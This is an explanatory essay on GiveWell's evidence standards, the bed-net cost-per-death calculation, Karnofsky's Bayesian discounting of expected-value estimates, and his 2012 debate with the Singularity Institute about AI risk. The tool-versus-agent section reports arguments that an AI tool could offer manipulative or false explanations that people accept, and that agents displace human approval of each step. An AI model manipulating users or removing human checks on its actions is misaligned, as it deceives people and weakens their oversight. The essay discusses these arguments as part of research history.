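# Hits-based giving and Open Philanthropy's change of evidence standards for AI risk

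## What did GiveWell count as good evidence, and how did Open Philanthropy grow out of it?

Hits-based giving means funding projects that will mostly fail, expecting a few very large successes to outweigh the failures. Open Philanthropy, a funder in San Francisco, published its case for giving this way in 2016. That year its co-founder Holden Karnofsky also explained why, after years of doubt, he had come to treat the risks of advanced artificial intelligence as a priority. He had made his name with nearly the opposite approach at GiveWell, the charity evaluator that Open Philanthropy grew out of. GiveWell steered donors towards programmes that strong evidence already supported.

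A funder's evidence standard is what it must know or be shown before it pays for a project. Every funder has one, written or not, and GiveWell wrote its own down in unusual detail.

### What GiveWell asked of a charity

Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell in 2007. Open Philanthropy later said they meant it for people like themselves, who were interested in giving, had little time to research the options, and wanted charities with a lot of evidence behind them. In the first year they invited applications from a wide range of nonprofits and asked each for a convincing case that its work was proven, cost-effective and scalable.

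"Proven" meant empirical evidence showed the work improving people's lives. "Cost-effective" meant the work changed many lives significantly for relatively little money. "Scalable" meant the charity could make good use of further donations, a condition GiveWell later called "room for more funding". GiveWell's *Our Criteria* (2012) also lists transparency, since nobody can check the other criteria unless a charity shares its records.

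The standard suited GiveWell's intended donors. GiveWell's *Selecting program-based health interventions* (2008) describes them as people without expertise in the issues or personal connections to particular organisations. Such donors can hardly tell a good plan from a bad one by talking to the person who runs it, but they can rely on a published trial.

GiveWell learned from the applications where to look for such trials. Karnofsky (2012) wrote in *Some History Behind Our Shifting Approach to Research* that the most convincing evidence usually concerned a type of programme, such as handing out bed nets, and that few charities' in-house evidence added much to it. From 2008, GiveWell's staff therefore read the academic research on aid, listed the programmes with strong evidence, and looked for charities that ran them.

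### Bed nets as the worked case

The Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which GiveWell has funded since 2012, is one charity that passes this test. AMF buys insecticide-treated nets, and national malaria programmes distribute them to households in mass campaigns.

The trials of treated nets are about as good as evidence in this field gets. *Insecticide‐treated nets for preventing malaria* (Pryce, Richardson and Lengeler, 2018) is a systematic review of 23 studies, done for Cochrane, a network that publishes such reviews in medicine. In five trials with 200,833 participants, child deaths from all causes were 17% lower with treated nets than with no nets (95% confidence interval 11% to 23%), according to the summary carried by the medical reference service Skyscape.

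Getting from there to a cost per life saved takes a chain of multiplications. GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023) works through the case of Uganda. Each net costs $4.25 to deliver. GiveWell estimates that people use 63% of the nets, that 1.8 people sleep under each net in use, and that 17% of the sleepers are children under five, who are at the highest risk. So:

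$4.25 ÷ (0.63 × 1.8 × 0.17) ≈ $22 for each child under five who sleeps under a net

A grant of $1 million then covers about 45,000 young children, and each net gives about two years of effective protection. Without nets, roughly 0.64% of these children would die each year from malaria or causes associated with it. GiveWell estimates that nets cut that rate by 51%:

45,000 × 2 × 0.0064 × 0.51 ≈ 294 deaths averted, or about $3,400 for each one

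GiveWell then makes several adjustments, and the largest deduction, 32%, allows for other funders moving their money elsewhere because GiveWell has paid. The final estimate for Uganda is about $5,000 per death averted, and estimates across the places GiveWell supports range from $3,000 to $8,000. These estimates change over time, and an earlier GiveWell report, since replaced, gave $182 to $1,126.

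Much of the chain is judgment. GiveWell takes 10% off the rate of net use seen in the trials, because people probably use nets less when no researcher is visiting, and admits it has no specific calculation behind the 10%. For each death that official estimates attribute directly to malaria, it adds 0.75 of a death from other causes to which malaria contributed, and calls this a highly uncertain best guess. Nearly a third of the modelled benefit in Uganda is higher income in later life. That part rests on two studies of historical malaria eradication campaigns, whose combined result GiveWell discounts by 70% because it is unsure of their quality. GiveWell also puts different benefits on a single scale using moral weights, which no trial could produce. Doubling one person's consumption for a year counts as 1, averting the death of a child under five as 116, and averting the death of someone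 older as 73.

"Proven" meant that researchers had tested the central causal claim by experiment, and that many of the remaining guesses were about things somebody could measure. It didn't mean that GiveWell knew the answer to within a few per cent. For a long time GiveWell did less of this measuring than one might expect, and in 2023 it called its lack of checks on its past predictions a weakness.

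It did run such a check before its largest grant, $276 million to AMF for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which it approved in May 2026. Campaigns there reach different provinces at different times. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* describes how staff compared nearby households on opposite sides of a provincial border, where one side had recently received nets and the other had not. Malaria infections and child deaths were both lower on the side with new nets. The analysis has not been peer reviewed, and GiveWell was still checking an independent researcher's replication when it published. The same survey data showed how fast nets wear out. Just after a campaign, more than 80% of children under one slept under a net. After two years around 50% did, and after three years the predicted figure was about 20%. GiveWell responded by funding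 more frequent campaigns in up to five provinces.

This is a feedback loop, in which people repeatedly try something, observe the result and adjust. It reduces the uncertainty but doesn't remove it. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) gives a best guess that the grant will avert 67,000 deaths and be 16 times as valuable per dollar as GiveWell's benchmark. But the middle half of the plausible range runs from 5.4 to 20.8 times, so its low end is below the funding bar of 6. The grant will pay for 92 million nets, and GiveWell thinks about 46 million of them would not have gone out otherwise. Only those count toward the grant's counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens with the grant and what would have happened without it.

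### Why GiveWell looked beyond its own test

Few charities could meet all these requirements, and by 2011 GiveWell found its approach restrictive. That September, Karnofsky (2011) complained of two constraints in *Announcing GiveWell Labs*. GiveWell had declared its areas of focus in advance and turned away charities outside them. It also had to recommend charities without knowing how much money would follow, which limited it to those that could use almost any amount. GiveWell Labs, a new part of its research, would drop both restrictions and consider any giving opportunity in any sector. It would take about a quarter of GiveWell's research time and start with at least $1 million that donors had committed in advance.

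A few days later, in *Why GiveWell Labs?*, Karnofsky (2011) gave another reason for widening the search. He wrote that most of the money GiveWell influenced came from a small number of large donors, and that people who gave more than $1 million a year generally wanted to fund whole projects. GiveWell had little to offer them. He acknowledged that the more kinds of project a funder considers, the harder it is to apply the same principles to all of them and the easier it is to give on a whim. A specialist can also learn from past successes and failures in one area. But he thought the choice of sector might matter more than anything else a donor decides, and that a new donor cannot know beforehand which sector is best.

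By July 2012, after more than three years of searching, Karnofsky did not expect to find more top charities of the old type in the near future. Few interventions had strong evidence that carried over from one place to another, and these were concentrated in global health and nutrition. Other fields were very far from having useful data, which he thought might be because their results are inherently hard to measure. Large funders often worked directly with governments on the proven programmes, which left few independent charities to recommend. GiveWell could have waited for more to appear, perhaps shrinking in the meantime, but Karnofsky thought this would leave too much good undone.

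None of the reasons in these posts concerned AI. The funder decided to look beyond proven charities because there was a shortage of them, years before it paid for AI work. This counts against the suspicion that it loosened its standard in order to fund AI, but it doesn't show whether the looser standard was a good one.

### From GiveWell Labs to Coefficient Giving

The main partner in the new project was Good Ventures, the foundation that Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, set up in 2011 to give away their fortune within their lifetimes. Coefficient Giving's *Our History* traces GiveWell Labs to Tuna and Moskovitz's meeting with GiveWell that year, though announcements at the time mention only unnamed donors. The partners worked out three criteria for choosing causes: importance (how much is at stake), neglectedness (how little others do) and tractability (how far money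 can help). In 2013 they began to explore scientific research and global catastrophic risks.

In August 2014 GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project. Karnofsky (2014) wrote in *Open Philanthropy Project (formerly GiveWell Labs)* that "open" meant both openness to many causes and openness about the work. At first the project was only a brand, and its staff formally belonged to GiveWell or Good Ventures. It legally separated from GiveWell on 1 June 2017, so the 2016 essays on hits-based giving and on AI appeared while it was still part of GiveWell. Karnofsky (2017) wrote in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization* that the shared identity was hurting both sides. Some people misread what the project wanted to fund because they associated it with GiveWell, and he did not want its more debatable grants to damage GiveWell's reputation for thoroughness.

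The organisation shortened its name to Open Philanthropy in late 2019 and became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. By then it was working with many donors besides Good Ventures. The old name also suggested more transparency than the funder still practised. In its early years, staff published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert, but Coefficient Giving acknowledged in *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) that this "didn't scale well".

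Accounts differ slightly on how much of GiveWell's standard survived the move. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, wrote in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that the goal was to extend GiveWell's focus on cost-effectiveness beyond areas that already had a lot of evidence. Karnofsky had said more bluntly that the project dropped the emphasis on evidence-backed, cost-effective, scalable organisations and took up important, neglected and tractable causes. The two accounts are consistent if the funder still aimed to do the most good per dollar but no longer required proof before it paid. The funder also continued to support proven charities. Coefficient Giving (2026) announced that it had raised its 2026 allocation to GiveWell's recommendations to $1 billion, and it provided $212 million of the Congo grant.

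### Expected value and the people who reasoned from it

When funders lack proof, they usually compare projects by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability.

- Project A will certainly save 10 lives: 1 × 10 = 10.
- Project B has a 1% chance of saving 5,000 lives and otherwise saves nobody: 0.01 × 5,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 50.

By this measure B is five times as good as A, although B will almost certainly achieve nothing. People disagree about how to estimate the 1% and the 5,000, but rarely about the multiplication.

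Effective altruism is a movement, named in 2011, whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. GiveWell's recommendations were an important part of the movement early on. Its members have since divided their efforts mainly among global poverty, animal welfare and threats to humanity's survival.

The rationalist community overlaps with it but began separately, around Overcoming Bias, a blog that the economist Robin Hanson started in 2006, and LessWrong, a forum that the writer and AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky launched in 2009. Its members wrote about probability, errors of judgment and the danger that a machine smarter than people might pursue the wrong goals.

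The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was devoted entirely to that danger. Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000, and it was called the Singularity Institute until 2013. Its researchers worked mainly on the theory of how to give a powerful AI system goals that fit human values. Donations funded MIRI, and Karnofsky was a prominent skeptic of it for some years.

The case for funding MIRI was argued differently from the case for nets. It started from general claims: that machines could come to exceed human intelligence, that a very capable system with badly chosen goals could do enormous harm, and that hardly anyone was working on the problem. These claims led to the conclusion that money spent on the problem was worth a great deal. GiveWell had told its readers to distrust this kind of reasoning from first principles. It described its own approach as putting heavy weight on evidence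 of effectiveness, "not just conceptual logic". Nobody can run a randomised trial of averting a catastrophe that has never happened, and if a step in the argument is wrong, there may be no survey two years later to reveal it, as there was for the worn-out nets. But a donor who insists on trials will never fund work on such a danger, even if it is real. Berger accepts this trade-off in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, arguing that the potential benefit of grants against global catastrophes can more than make up for the lost chance to learn and adjust.

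## Why did Karnofsky at first reject speculative giving and work on AI risk?

Karnofsky's doubts about AI work began with a general distrust of the arithmetic people used to justify it. He explained this distrust most fully in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (August 2011). He addressed it to donors who guess a probability and a payoff, multiply the two, and give to the charity with the highest result.

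One of Karnofsky's examples was a 2010 argument by Will Crouch of Giving What We Can, a group that promotes giving to effective charities. Crouch was discussing Deworm the World, which spent about 74% of its money on programmes that treat people for parasitic worms. A published estimate put the cost of deworming at $3.40 for each disability-adjusted life-year (roughly, a year of healthy life saved). Even if the charity wasted the other 26%, the cost would rise only to $3.40 ÷ 0.74, or about $4.60. That was still very good, so Crouch thought GiveWell could recommend the charity without looking into the rest of its work. Karnofsky objected that Crouch had allowed for waste but not for the possibility that the $3.40 estimate was badly wrong.

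Karnofsky thought such reasoning failed a test of common sense. A man who could certainly save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit might make a wild guess that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives. If he simply compared the two numbers, he would let the child drown. Donors who reasoned this way would also encourage charities to be secretive, since publishing their records might reveal that they did worse than the theoretical estimate donors would otherwise rely on. Karnofsky said he trusted these intuitions more than the mathematics he then offered to support them.

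### How the adjustment works

He introduced the mathematics with restaurant reviews. Most people would rather eat at a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars than at one with three reviews averaging 5. BeerAdvocate, a site where drinkers rate beers, handled cases like this by giving every beer the equivalent of ten extra reviews at the site's average score, then 3.66. With those numbers, the restaurant with three perfect reviews would score about 3.97 and the one with 200 reviews about 4.70.

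An estimate that is much higher than the rest is probably high partly because of luck, so it makes sense to mark it down even if such estimates are generally as likely to be too low as too high. Toby Ord, a philosopher who also worked with Giving What We Can, gave an example in the comments on GiveWell's post. The average IQ score is 100, and if someone scores 150 on one test, the best guess for their next score is below 150, even though the test isn't biased.

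Charities don't come with a number of reviews, so Karnofsky needed another way to decide how much an estimate should count. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for him. It starts from a prior, the distribution of values one expects before seeing an estimate for the particular case. Suppose the prior is a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve) with mean m and variance s², and someone offers an estimate x whose error has variance e². Then:

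adjusted value = (m/s² + x/e²) ÷ (1/s² + 1/e²)

This is an average of the prior mean and the estimate, each weighted by the inverse of its variance, so the less certain number counts for less. Moving an estimate towards the prior in this way is called a Bayesian adjustment.

Suppose a donor is choosing between two projects and thinks a typical grant is worth 1 unit of good, with a standard deviation of 1 (m = 1 and s = 1).

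- Project A has an estimated value of 1,000, with an error of 1,000: (1 + 0.001) ÷ (1 + 0.000001) ≈ 1.001.
- Project B has an estimated value of 10, with an error of 5: (1 + 0.4) ÷ (1 + 0.04) ≈ 1.35.

If the donor takes the estimates literally, A is a hundred times as good as B. After the adjustment, B looks better, and the huge estimate for A raises the donor's expectation by only a thousandth of a unit.

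Better evidence would raise project B's adjusted value to 5.5 if it cut the error from 5 to 1. The donor could get the same result by averaging 25 estimates of 10, each with an independent error of 5, because averaging would reduce the error to 1. If 25 people had all taken their figure from the same essay, averaging would barely reduce the error. This is why Karnofsky gave much more weight to conclusions supported by several unrelated lines of analysis.

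Karnofsky didn't expect anyone to run the formula on real charities. To choose m and s for a deworming charity, a donor has to decide whether to compare it with other deworming charities, health charities in general, or everything people do to help others, and nobody has those averages. He preferred to state his intuition openly and let critics attack it. He admitted that relying on intuition can be an excuse for believing what one wants, but he thought a rough formula was usually worse because it left out so much of what people know.

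### Pascal's mugging

The adjustment also gave Karnofsky an answer to Pascal's mugging, an argument in which a tiny probability of an enormous payoff outweighs everything else. In the story behind the name, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to harm an unimaginable number of people with magic powers if he doesn't get it. The victim thinks he is almost certainly lying, but however small a probability she gives the threat, he can name a number of people large enough to make paying look like the better bet.

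A cautious victim might say that she is 99.99% sure the threat is empty and count only the remaining 0.01%. Karnofsky showed that this discount, which sounds severe, is far too small. He assumed a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a claim of value X so rough that the truth could easily be 0 or 2X, which means that the error is about as large as X itself. Putting these into the formula gives:

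adjusted value = X ÷ (X² + 1)

For large X, the adjusted value is just under 1/X, so a bigger claim is worth less. It is about 0.1 if the stranger claims 10 and about 0.001 if he claims 1,000. If he claims a million, the victim with the 99.99% discount still thinks the deal is worth 100, while under the formula it is worth about a millionth.

The argument depends on the error growing along with the claim. If the error stayed the same size while X went up, the adjusted value would go up too, and the formula would favor paying the mugger. Karnofsky's assumption seems right for a stranger in the street, who has no more evidence that he can harm a trillion people than that he can harm ten. It's less obviously right for a scientist who can explain where a very large number came from. A donor using the formula has to find out how good the evidence is, and she can't use it to dismiss every very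 large claim in advance as a mugging.

### Objections to the adjustment

Karnofsky also posted *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They're Unbiased)* on LessWrong, with a note presenting it as a new "solution" to the mugging problem. Some readers welcomed it. *Error adjusted expected value* (2011), a post on a philosophy blog, took it as support for an old suspicion that a rough guess about some futuristic technology destroying the world should not count the same as a well-established probability of an asteroid strike.

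Several commenters thought Karnofsky had conflated whether to maximise expected value with how to calculate it. Ord wrote that hardly anyone disputed the goal and that the real target was the use of unadjusted numbers. Karnofsky agreed that he wanted to do as much expected good as possible, and he considered himself risk-neutral in his giving. So a donor could accept everything in the post and still fund a long shot, such as a project with a 1% chance of success, if she had good grounds for the 1% and for the size of the payoff.

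Amodei thought the disagreement was more fundamental than that. He wrote that expected value could be the right goal and still be a bad working method, much as nobody would explain the Second World War by simulating every elementary particle on earth. Jonah Sinick, another commenter, argued that if the best charities are hundreds or thousands of times better than the average, finding them matters more than anything else, and unaided intuition is poor at noticing differences of that size. He wanted donors to keep making explicit calculations and to get better at them. Sinick has a point, since people who don't multiply can easily treat a good project and one a thousand times better as about equally good. But he also wanted to check the calculations against expert opinion and common sense, so in practice his approach was fairly close to Karnofsky's.

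David Barry, a reader with no connection to either group, showed how much the result depends on the prior. He started from an estimate of $100 per life saved for charities that treat schistosomiasis (a disease caused by parasitic worms) and assumed that it described the top 5% of such charities. An average one would save a life for about $4,500 if the middle 95% differed in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, but for about $260 if they differed by a factor of only 10. His point about the prior stands, although he realised a few days later that he had not adjusted the $100 itself.

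In the two-project example, the ranking depends on the donor's prior, even when the projects and the evidence stay the same. With s = 1, project B wins. With s = 1,000, which represents a donor who starts out thinking that grants vary enormously in value, project A has an adjusted value of about 500 and B of about 10. Karnofsky's own prior was skeptical because, in his experience, the more GiveWell dug into an estimate, the more unwarranted optimism it found. GiveWell's follow-up post *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* mentions major problems in one of the most prominent sources of cost-effectiveness estimates for aid. This is evidence about estimates in global health, but weaker evidence about fields that GiveWell had barely looked at.

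Ord's main technical objection was to the bell curve. He held that normal and log-normal distributions were wrong for Pascal's mugging and some other cases with extreme stakes. He thought they weren't strictly right even for health programmes, since a few do harm and a few save more money than they cost. Karnofsky replied that the curve was a reasonable approximation for what one person's actions achieve, and that most of his argument didn't depend on it. The mugging result does largely depend on it, because under a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1, a true value of 1,000 is practically impossible before anyone looks at the evidence. A prior with heavier tails gives such values more probability, so it discounts large claims less.

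Another reader, Guy Srinivasan, noticed that the log-normal version of the mathematics seemed to confuse a mean with a median. He redid the calculation and found that the conclusion still held, since very rough estimates still changed the result very little.

In 2013 Tobi Fankhänel raised a different problem, citing research by the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who found that very simple formulas often predict better than experts using their overall judgment. If so, Karnofsky's preference for intuition over rough formulas might be a mistake. Karnofsky replied, correctly, that a simple scoring rule is very different from a long chain of guessed probabilities, but this doesn't show that his intuition would beat the scoring rule.

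The post therefore gives a good reason not to rank charities by unadjusted guesses, but a weaker reason to trust any particular discount to those guesses. It doesn't settle whether work on AI risk is worth funding, and Karnofsky said at the time that it didn't cover his views on threats to human survival.

### The case against the Singularity Institute

People had asked Karnofsky about AI risk for years. In a short statement in June 2010, he said he didn't see the Singularity Institute (later renamed MIRI) as a strong opportunity for donors (GiveWell, 2010). He planned to attend its conference, the Singularity Summit, and said he might change his mind in either direction. The institute was outside GiveWell's scope at the time, but this was no longer an obstacle after 2011, when GiveWell Labs took on a wider range of causes.

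Karnofsky then posted *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* on LessWrong on 11 May 2012. GiveWell supported the decision not to recommend the institute, but Karnofsky took sole responsibility for the arguments.

Karnofsky began by summarizing the institute's argument as he understood it. Within the next 20 to 100 years, somebody may build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant a computer vastly more intelligent than people in every relevant way. It will probably have a utility function, a rule that scores possible outcomes, and will act to get the highest score. It will be too powerful for anyone to stop. Human values are a tiny subset of the values it could have, so unless its designers take great care, it will pursue something else and destroy humanity in the process. The institute wanted to work out beforehand how to make a utility function "Friendly", meaning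 reasonably in harmony with what people want.

Karnofsky's first objection was that nobody could safely rely on such a theory. He imagined that the institute had built its AGI, had a formal argument that it was Friendly, and had got 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people to check the argument. Even then, he put the chance of disaster above 90% if someone switched the AGI on. He quoted a comment by Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor, about cryptography, where researchers have proved systems secure and later discovered that the proof was wrong or that they had proved the wrong thing. The AGI's designers would not have decades of practice in which to make and correct such mistakes. Karnofsky argued that complex plans usually fail without feedback loops, which this plan lacked.

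He also thought the institute was preparing for one very specific future. Computers already outperformed people at a growing number of tasks. By the time anyone could build an AGI, these narrower systems might have changed the world so much that any theory written in 2012 would be useless. He compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use. He put the chance above 90% that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant, unimportant or close to meaningless.

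Both figures are guesses, and Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for the one about disaster. By the standard of his own 2011 post, they should carry little weight, though the reasoning behind them is more persuasive. A theory that fails nine times out of ten could still be worth having if the alternative fails every time, but Karnofsky believed there was a much safer alternative.

### Tools and agents

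Karnofsky distinguished between two kinds of software, tools and agents. Both calculate which action would score best, but a tool explains the result to a user, who decides what to do, while an agent carries out the action itself. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one to the driver, who can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. He believed that nearly all existing software either ran as a tool or could easily be made to do so, and he expected that an AGI could also be built to display the best action instead of executing it.

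If so, people could ask a tool-AGI for help with the safety problem itself, and could use it to test a utility function before giving that function to any agent. The institute seemed to assume that an AGI would be an agent. Karnofsky therefore feared that it was drawing people towards the more dangerous design, and he concluded that any effect its work had on the risk of extinction would be to increase it. This objection is much stronger than the 2011 Bayesian adjustment, which only reduces the estimated benefit of the work. If the work does harm, higher stakes make funding it worse.

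Yudkowsky replied in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that "show me the plan and don't do anything" is simple to say in English but not to build. Google Maps doesn't check every route, and a machine solving much harder problems couldn't check every plan, so its designers would need to understand how it selects plans to check. For the Rubik's Cube, researchers needed about 15 years to prove that some position takes at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that can solve any position in 20. They had to do original mathematics and write new software. A tool that could beat people at such problems would need to do the same, so it would have to be much more capable than a route planner.

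Explaining the answer is hard as well. Suppose the tool recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that it will produce a protein that cures cancer. No human can check by hand how the protein will fold, so the user has to trust the recommendation. The designers could tell the system to prefer plans that people understand and accept, but then it would search for whatever explanations people accept, some of which would be false or manipulative. Yudkowsky thought the designers of a safe tool would have to solve many of the same problems as the designers of a safe agent, and would need the same skills. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, added that judging between tools, agents and other designs was part of the job its researchers were training for.

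Yudkowsky also denied that the institute had been negligent in not discussing the idea. John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and I. J. Good, all pioneers of the field, had not seen it as the obvious solution, and other researchers each favoured a different one. He thought Karnofsky was wrong about ordinary software too. Computers reallocate memory without the user's permission, cars adjust their fuel mixture without the driver's input, and trading programs place orders in microseconds. Programmers leave a decision to a person when that is worth the delay, which it often isn't.

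These replies weaken the charge of negligence more than the claim that tools are safer. In a comment under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Yudkowsky wrote that he didn't completely deny a difference in safety. He thought it was much smaller than the words "tool" and "agent" suggest, because a badly designed tool goes wrong in mostly the same way as a badly designed agent. Some readers objected that he had picked an extraordinarily powerful kind of tool and said little about the many weaker ones that might still be very useful. Karnofsky still seems partly right that keeping a person between the plan and the action removes some dangers, though it removes fewer as the plans become harder to understand.

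People might not keep to tools, however. Karnofsky had considered whether a team racing for power would build an agent anyway. He replied that anyone so reckless would also ignore a theory of Friendliness, so the remedy was better security. But people also turn tools into agents for ordinary reasons. A systems administrator commenting on the post said he routinely wrote programs that answered a question and, once they did so reliably, let them act on the answer with as little human input as possible. Someone like this isn't reckless and might gladly use a safety theory if one existed.

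The writer Gwern Branwen later developed the point in his essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He argued that agents would have an economic advantage because they don't have to wait for a person to approve each step. He also expected them to become more intelligent than tools, since a system learns faster when it can choose which data to gather, which calculations to run and which outside programs to use. If he was right, a developer who insisted on tools would lose to competitors who built agents.

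AI agents are now widely used, and developers often build them from the same models that answer questions in a chat window. Karnofsky was right that designers can offer one system as both a tool and an agent. He was too optimistic in treating the tool as the default form of advanced AI, because many users are happy to let AI act for them as well as advise them. The spread of agents supports Yudkowsky and Branwen on what people would choose to build, but it doesn't show that tools would have been just as dangerous.

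### Doubts about the organisation, and the silence of experts

GiveWell could usually judge a charity by whether it was repeating something that had worked before. The institute was trying to do something new, so Karnofsky felt he had to judge its people, and he warned that this might come across as personal.

Karnofsky gave a lot of weight to the institute's lack of impressive endorsements, which he took as evidence that its arguments were weak. Its claims had enormous implications, so he reasoned that more accomplished people would have supported it publicly if it had argued them well. Supporters had mentioned the investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, but Karnofsky had found no public statement in which either man endorsed the institute's specific views, and from their talks he thought both men disagreed with those views.

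At least one person in the field had endorsed Yudkowsky. Moshe Looks, who led work on AGI at Google, told a conference in Oxford that AI developers really should listen to him. The Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn quoted this remark in Tallinn and Karnofsky (2011), the published exchange in which Karnofsky first set out the tool idea. One remark doesn't amount to the support Karnofsky was asking for.

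Experts' silence about an argument counts against it only if they have studied it and found it wrong. They may instead have never read it, and Karnofsky didn't show which was more common. But his demand made sense for a donor who couldn't judge the technical questions alone. Under his 2011 formula, each qualified person who independently examined the argument and accepted it would have reduced the error in the estimate. The institute's supporters couldn't provide this independent check, since many had learned the argument from the same few writers.

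Karnofsky wanted to see achievements for the same reason. The institute's staff and supporters often wrote as though they were unusually good at reasoning. He thought the best evidence of that would be success outsiders could recognise, such as a profitable company, a prestigious award or a clear innovation, and he found little. He had read and enjoyed most of the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on rationality, but observed that someone can write well about what makes a good basketball player without being able to play. He worried that people who were too sure of their own rationality would dismiss their critics as less rational instead of improving their own arguments.

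In his full response, Muehlhauser cited the Sequences as an achievement in their own right, along with the Singularity Summit and *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's popular online novel, which had attracted mathematicians and computer scientists. Karnofsky answered that if the institute wanted donors to judge it by this broader mission of teaching and outreach, it had more to prove. None of the three was a result in AI safety, though all could bring in people who might later produce one.

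He also saw a mismatch between the institute's goals and how its staff spent their time. When Karnofsky (2011) interviewed Jasen Murray and others at the institute that February, the first activity they listed was a plan to gather experts to make sense of the research on subjects such as diet. A year later, staff were putting much of their effort into LessWrong posts and rationality training, and the institute published few papers for its size. In 2009, someone had also stolen $118,803 from the institute, about 22% of its $541,080 budget that year. Karnofsky thought a theft that large pointed to a serious failure in hiring or financial controls, and was not satisfied with the institute's public account of it.

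The institute conceded most of this. After reading a draft, Muehlhauser told Karnofsky that the complaints were either correct, especially those about past competence, or wrong in ways that the institute had never clearly explained in writing. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he said the institute had "tested every method except the method of trying". When he became director, he phoned its advisers, and most of them said the institute had never asked for their advice. The institute had since consolidated its bank accounts, and three or four people now checked them regularly.

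Karnofsky had argued that donors would probably help the institute's mission more by withholding funds than by giving. Yudkowsky disagreed. He wrote that he had lacked the ability to run the organisation himself, and that it had lasted long enough to hire Muehlhauser only because donors kept funding it. A commenter replied that many of the improvements had cost very little and that a competent manager could have made them years earlier. Both could be right, since donations kept the institute open even though it was slow to improve.

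### "Even a tiny chance"

Some of the institute's supporters told Karnofsky that none of these faults mattered much, because the goal was so important that the institute would be a good investment even with a tiny probability of success. He regarded this as a form of Pascal's mugging and referred readers to his earlier posts. Karnofsky (2016) later wrote that most of the supporters he had met relied mainly on this argument, and that for some time he had thought it was their main disagreement.

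The institute's leaders didn't rely on the argument that a tiny chance of success was enough to justify giving. Karnofsky reported in 2012 that Yudkowsky and Michael Vassar, another prominent figure there, also rejected it, and that people like them believed donors should give only if they thought the institute was a strong organisation with strong arguments. Muehlhauser did acknowledge that some of his differences with Karnofsky came from the debate over Pascal's mugging. But he and Yudkowsky answered the critique by defending the arguments and reforming the organisation, which they would not have needed to do if a tiny chance were enough.

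Karnofsky wrote that he would have found the institute's case strong enough to invest in if the only open questions had been how soon AGI would come, how powerful it would be and whether it would attack people. So he was not dismissing AI risk because he thought it too improbable to bother with. He called reducing catastrophic risks a fairly promising area for philanthropy and planned to investigate it through GiveWell Labs. He suggested that donors who had already settled on this cause could put their money into a fund and wait for a better organisation to appear.

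Karnofsky also set out what would change his mind. He promised to read up to 50,000 words of replies authorised by the institute's director or a majority of its board, and said that more impressive achievements or endorsements might also persuade him. These conditions were much looser than GiveWell's for a bed-net charity. He asked for arguments that answered his objections and some outside sign that the people making them were competent, not for a trial or a cost per life saved.

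## What changed Karnofsky's mind between 2012 and 2016?

In 2012 Karnofsky said that better arguments, achievements or endorsements might change his mind about MIRI. On 6 September 2016 he announced in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) that he had gone from a skeptic of work on AI risk to an advocate. He had also changed his view of the effective altruism community and of how much a good project depends on feedback loops. The post summarised a longer personal document, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*.

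Karnofsky's change of mind mattered because Open Philanthropy deliberately gave individual leaders a large say in its choice of causes and grants. He compared it to a hedge fund or a venture capital firm, where a change in how the leaders see the world can change the strategy. AI risk remained one of the funder's focus areas after he left, in April 2024 according to Coefficient Giving.

### What the experts' silence seemed to mean

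When Karnofsky first heard of MIRI's worry in 2007, he accepted that AI might turn out to be one of the most important developments in history, and that a powerful AI system would not automatically have goals that fit human values. He thought the problem of giving it such goals, known as the value alignment problem, deserved more serious attention than it was getting. But he felt unqualified to judge MIRI's ideas, so he looked at who else accepted them, and hardly anyone with relevant expertise did.

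Karnofsky thought that the more important a topic is, the more likely it is that some community of people with credentials knows it deeply. So if those people didn't endorse MIRI, they probably had strong counterarguments that they weren't bothering to state. In 2011 he thought he had found one. None of the MIRI supporters he spoke to could explain to his satisfaction why advanced AI would be an agent, while friends in technical fields often found the tool idea intuitive. He guessed that the experts had the same argument in mind.

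How much a donor can learn from the experts' silence depends on whether they have examined the argument. Suppose the donor initially thinks the argument is equally likely to be sound or unsound. Suppose also that experts who examine it stay silent 90% of the time if it is unsound, because refuting it is a chore, and 20% of the time if it is sound. Experts who never examine it stay silent whether or not it is sound.

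- If there is a 90% chance that they examined it, the probability of silence is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.91 for an unsound argument and 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.28 for a sound one. The chance that the argument is sound falls from 50% to 0.28 ÷ (0.28 + 0.91) ≈ 24%.
- If there is only a 10% chance that they examined it, the two probabilities are 0.99 and 0.92, and the chance that the argument is sound is 0.92 ÷ (0.92 + 0.99) ≈ 48%.

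So a donor who discovers that nobody has looked into the risk should mostly stop treating silence about the risk as evidence against it, and return to her starting estimate of 50%. The discovery gives her no reason to go higher. Karnofsky needed other evidence to conclude that the risk was real.

### San Francisco and *Superintelligence*

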